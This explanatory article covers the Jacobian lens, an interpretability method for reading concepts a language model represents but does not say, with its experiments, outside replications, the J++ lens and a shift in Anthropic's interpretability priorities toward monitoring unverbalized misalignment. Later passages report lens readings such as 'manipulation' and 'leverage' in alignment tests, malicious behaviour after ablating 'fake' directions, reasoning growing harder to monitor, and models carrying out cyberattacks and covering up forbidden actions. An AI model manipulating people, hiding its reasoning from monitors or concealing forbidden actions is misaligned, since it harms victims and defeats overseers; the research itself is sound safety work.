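The logit lens, which turns an activation directly into words, assumes that a middle layer represents words in the same way as the last layer. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a correction for this called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Let h be the activation at some token in a middle layer, and let y be the activation in the last layer at the same token or a later one. The Jacobian ∂y/∂h is a matrix that gives the rate at which each entry of y changes as each entry of h changes. The lens averages it over many positions in 1,000 passages and uses the result to score every token in the vocabulary:

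J = average of ∂y/∂h

scores = U · norm(Jh)

Here U is the matrix that turns the final activation into logits, and norm is the model's usual rescaling step. The top-scoring words are the ones the activation tends to make the model say, now or later, across many contexts.

Suppose a middle layer represents "spider" by the direction (1, 0), while the last layer represents it by (0, 1). The logit lens would compare the middle layer's activation with (0, 1) and miss the word. If J maps (1, 0) to (0, 1), the J-lens detects the word.

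The lens amounts to a dictionary with one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Researchers don't have to label these directions, but they can look only for concepts that have a one-token name. *Verbalizable Representations* includes ways to handle longer names, but the basic lens can show a compound idea only in pieces. On the model with the planted objective, for instance, it showed "reward" and "bias", and the reader had to connect them.

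Gurnee and colleagues tested whether models use what the lens reads. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the activation's values along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the answer became "6". On 50 such prompts, swapping the unspoken intermediate step produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% in Claude Haiku 4.5. These swaps took effect at earlier layers than swaps of the answer, which is evidence against the possibility that the swaps worked because the "spider" direction might already have contained some of the answer "8".

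The researchers also computed directions for concepts without using the lens, then split each into a part made of up to 16 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part held 6–7% of the variance. When the model had to think of an item in a category and name it, swapping the lens part for another item's brought that item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. A small part of the activation therefore seems to determine most of what a model can report about a concept.

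### What the lens leaves out

Information can affect a model's behavior without appearing in the Jacobian lens. Sonnet 4.5 can wrap text at a consistent width, which requires keeping track of line length, but the lens showed no numbers while it did this. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared, and changing the corresponding directions in the activations changed the answer. Changing the same directions during ordinary wrapping had no effect. An auditor who doesn't see a word in the lens therefore can't conclude that the model lacks that information or isn't using it.

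Gurnee and colleagues used SAE features to check how much the lens covers. Only a small fraction of the features aligned with the lens directions, and most of the others concerned grammar and similar bookkeeping. This may explain why the lens is easier to read than a long list of SAE features. The small overlap also fits their estimate that the lens directions active at one time, typically about 25, never account for more than 10% of the variance in activations.

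The part of the activations that the lens reads is important for reasoning. Removing the ten strongest lens directions at each token, over a wide range of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but hardly affected tasks such as judging whether a review was positive. Performance on math problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly. The lens may therefore be most useful for studying reasoning that a model could have written down but didn't.

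In alignment tests, the lens showed words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" that did not appear in the model's answers. It also showed "fake" and "fictional", and removing the directions for these words sometimes made the model behave maliciously. These directions may track fiction rather than tests, as may those used to steer Sonnet 4.5. Donnelly and colleagues had also found the lens unreliable for detecting whether a model is aware of being tested.

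Outside researchers disagree about how much the lens improves on the older logit lens. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, even after the researchers gave the J-lens more data. These models are far smaller than Claude, so the result is better evidence about where the method works than about Anthropic's experiments on Sonnet 4.5. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* calls the lens a straightforward upgrade that takes little compute to use once trained, but points out that it shows which variables a model represents and reveals little about how the model computes them. Attribution graphs address how the model computes them. *Anthropic's J-Lens a research engineer's analysis* found that monitoring a small set of words added almost no overhead while a model generated text,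 which makes the lens more practical than an NLA for continuous monitoring.

In October, Anthropic published an improved version called the J++ lens, from a project led by Kola Ayonrinde. The original lens averages over positions, some of which contribute mostly noise. The J++ lens groups similar activations at each layer, computes a Jacobian for each group, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mainly discard groups that give poor results. It also changes how the Jacobians are calculated and filters out meaningless words. The result is still a single matrix per layer, so applying it takes no more compute. In Anthropic's tests, the J++ lens showed unspoken steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

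### Anthropic changes its priorities

Jack Lindsey, who worked on both the attribution graphs and these newer methods, described a change in the team's direction in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026). The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, it had moved toward research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on monitoring misalignment that models don't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behavior, along with basic research on how models think and generalize. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier.

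One reason to read activations is that a model's outputs and written reasoning may reveal less as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If more of the reasoning happens inside the model, developers need ways to monitor activations.

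The other reason is that developers now have real incidents to explain. Claude and other models have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was thinking when it acted and what influenced its decision. They can often find out by proposing an explanation of one transcript and testing it with experiments, which doesn't require the complete list of features that the original program sought.
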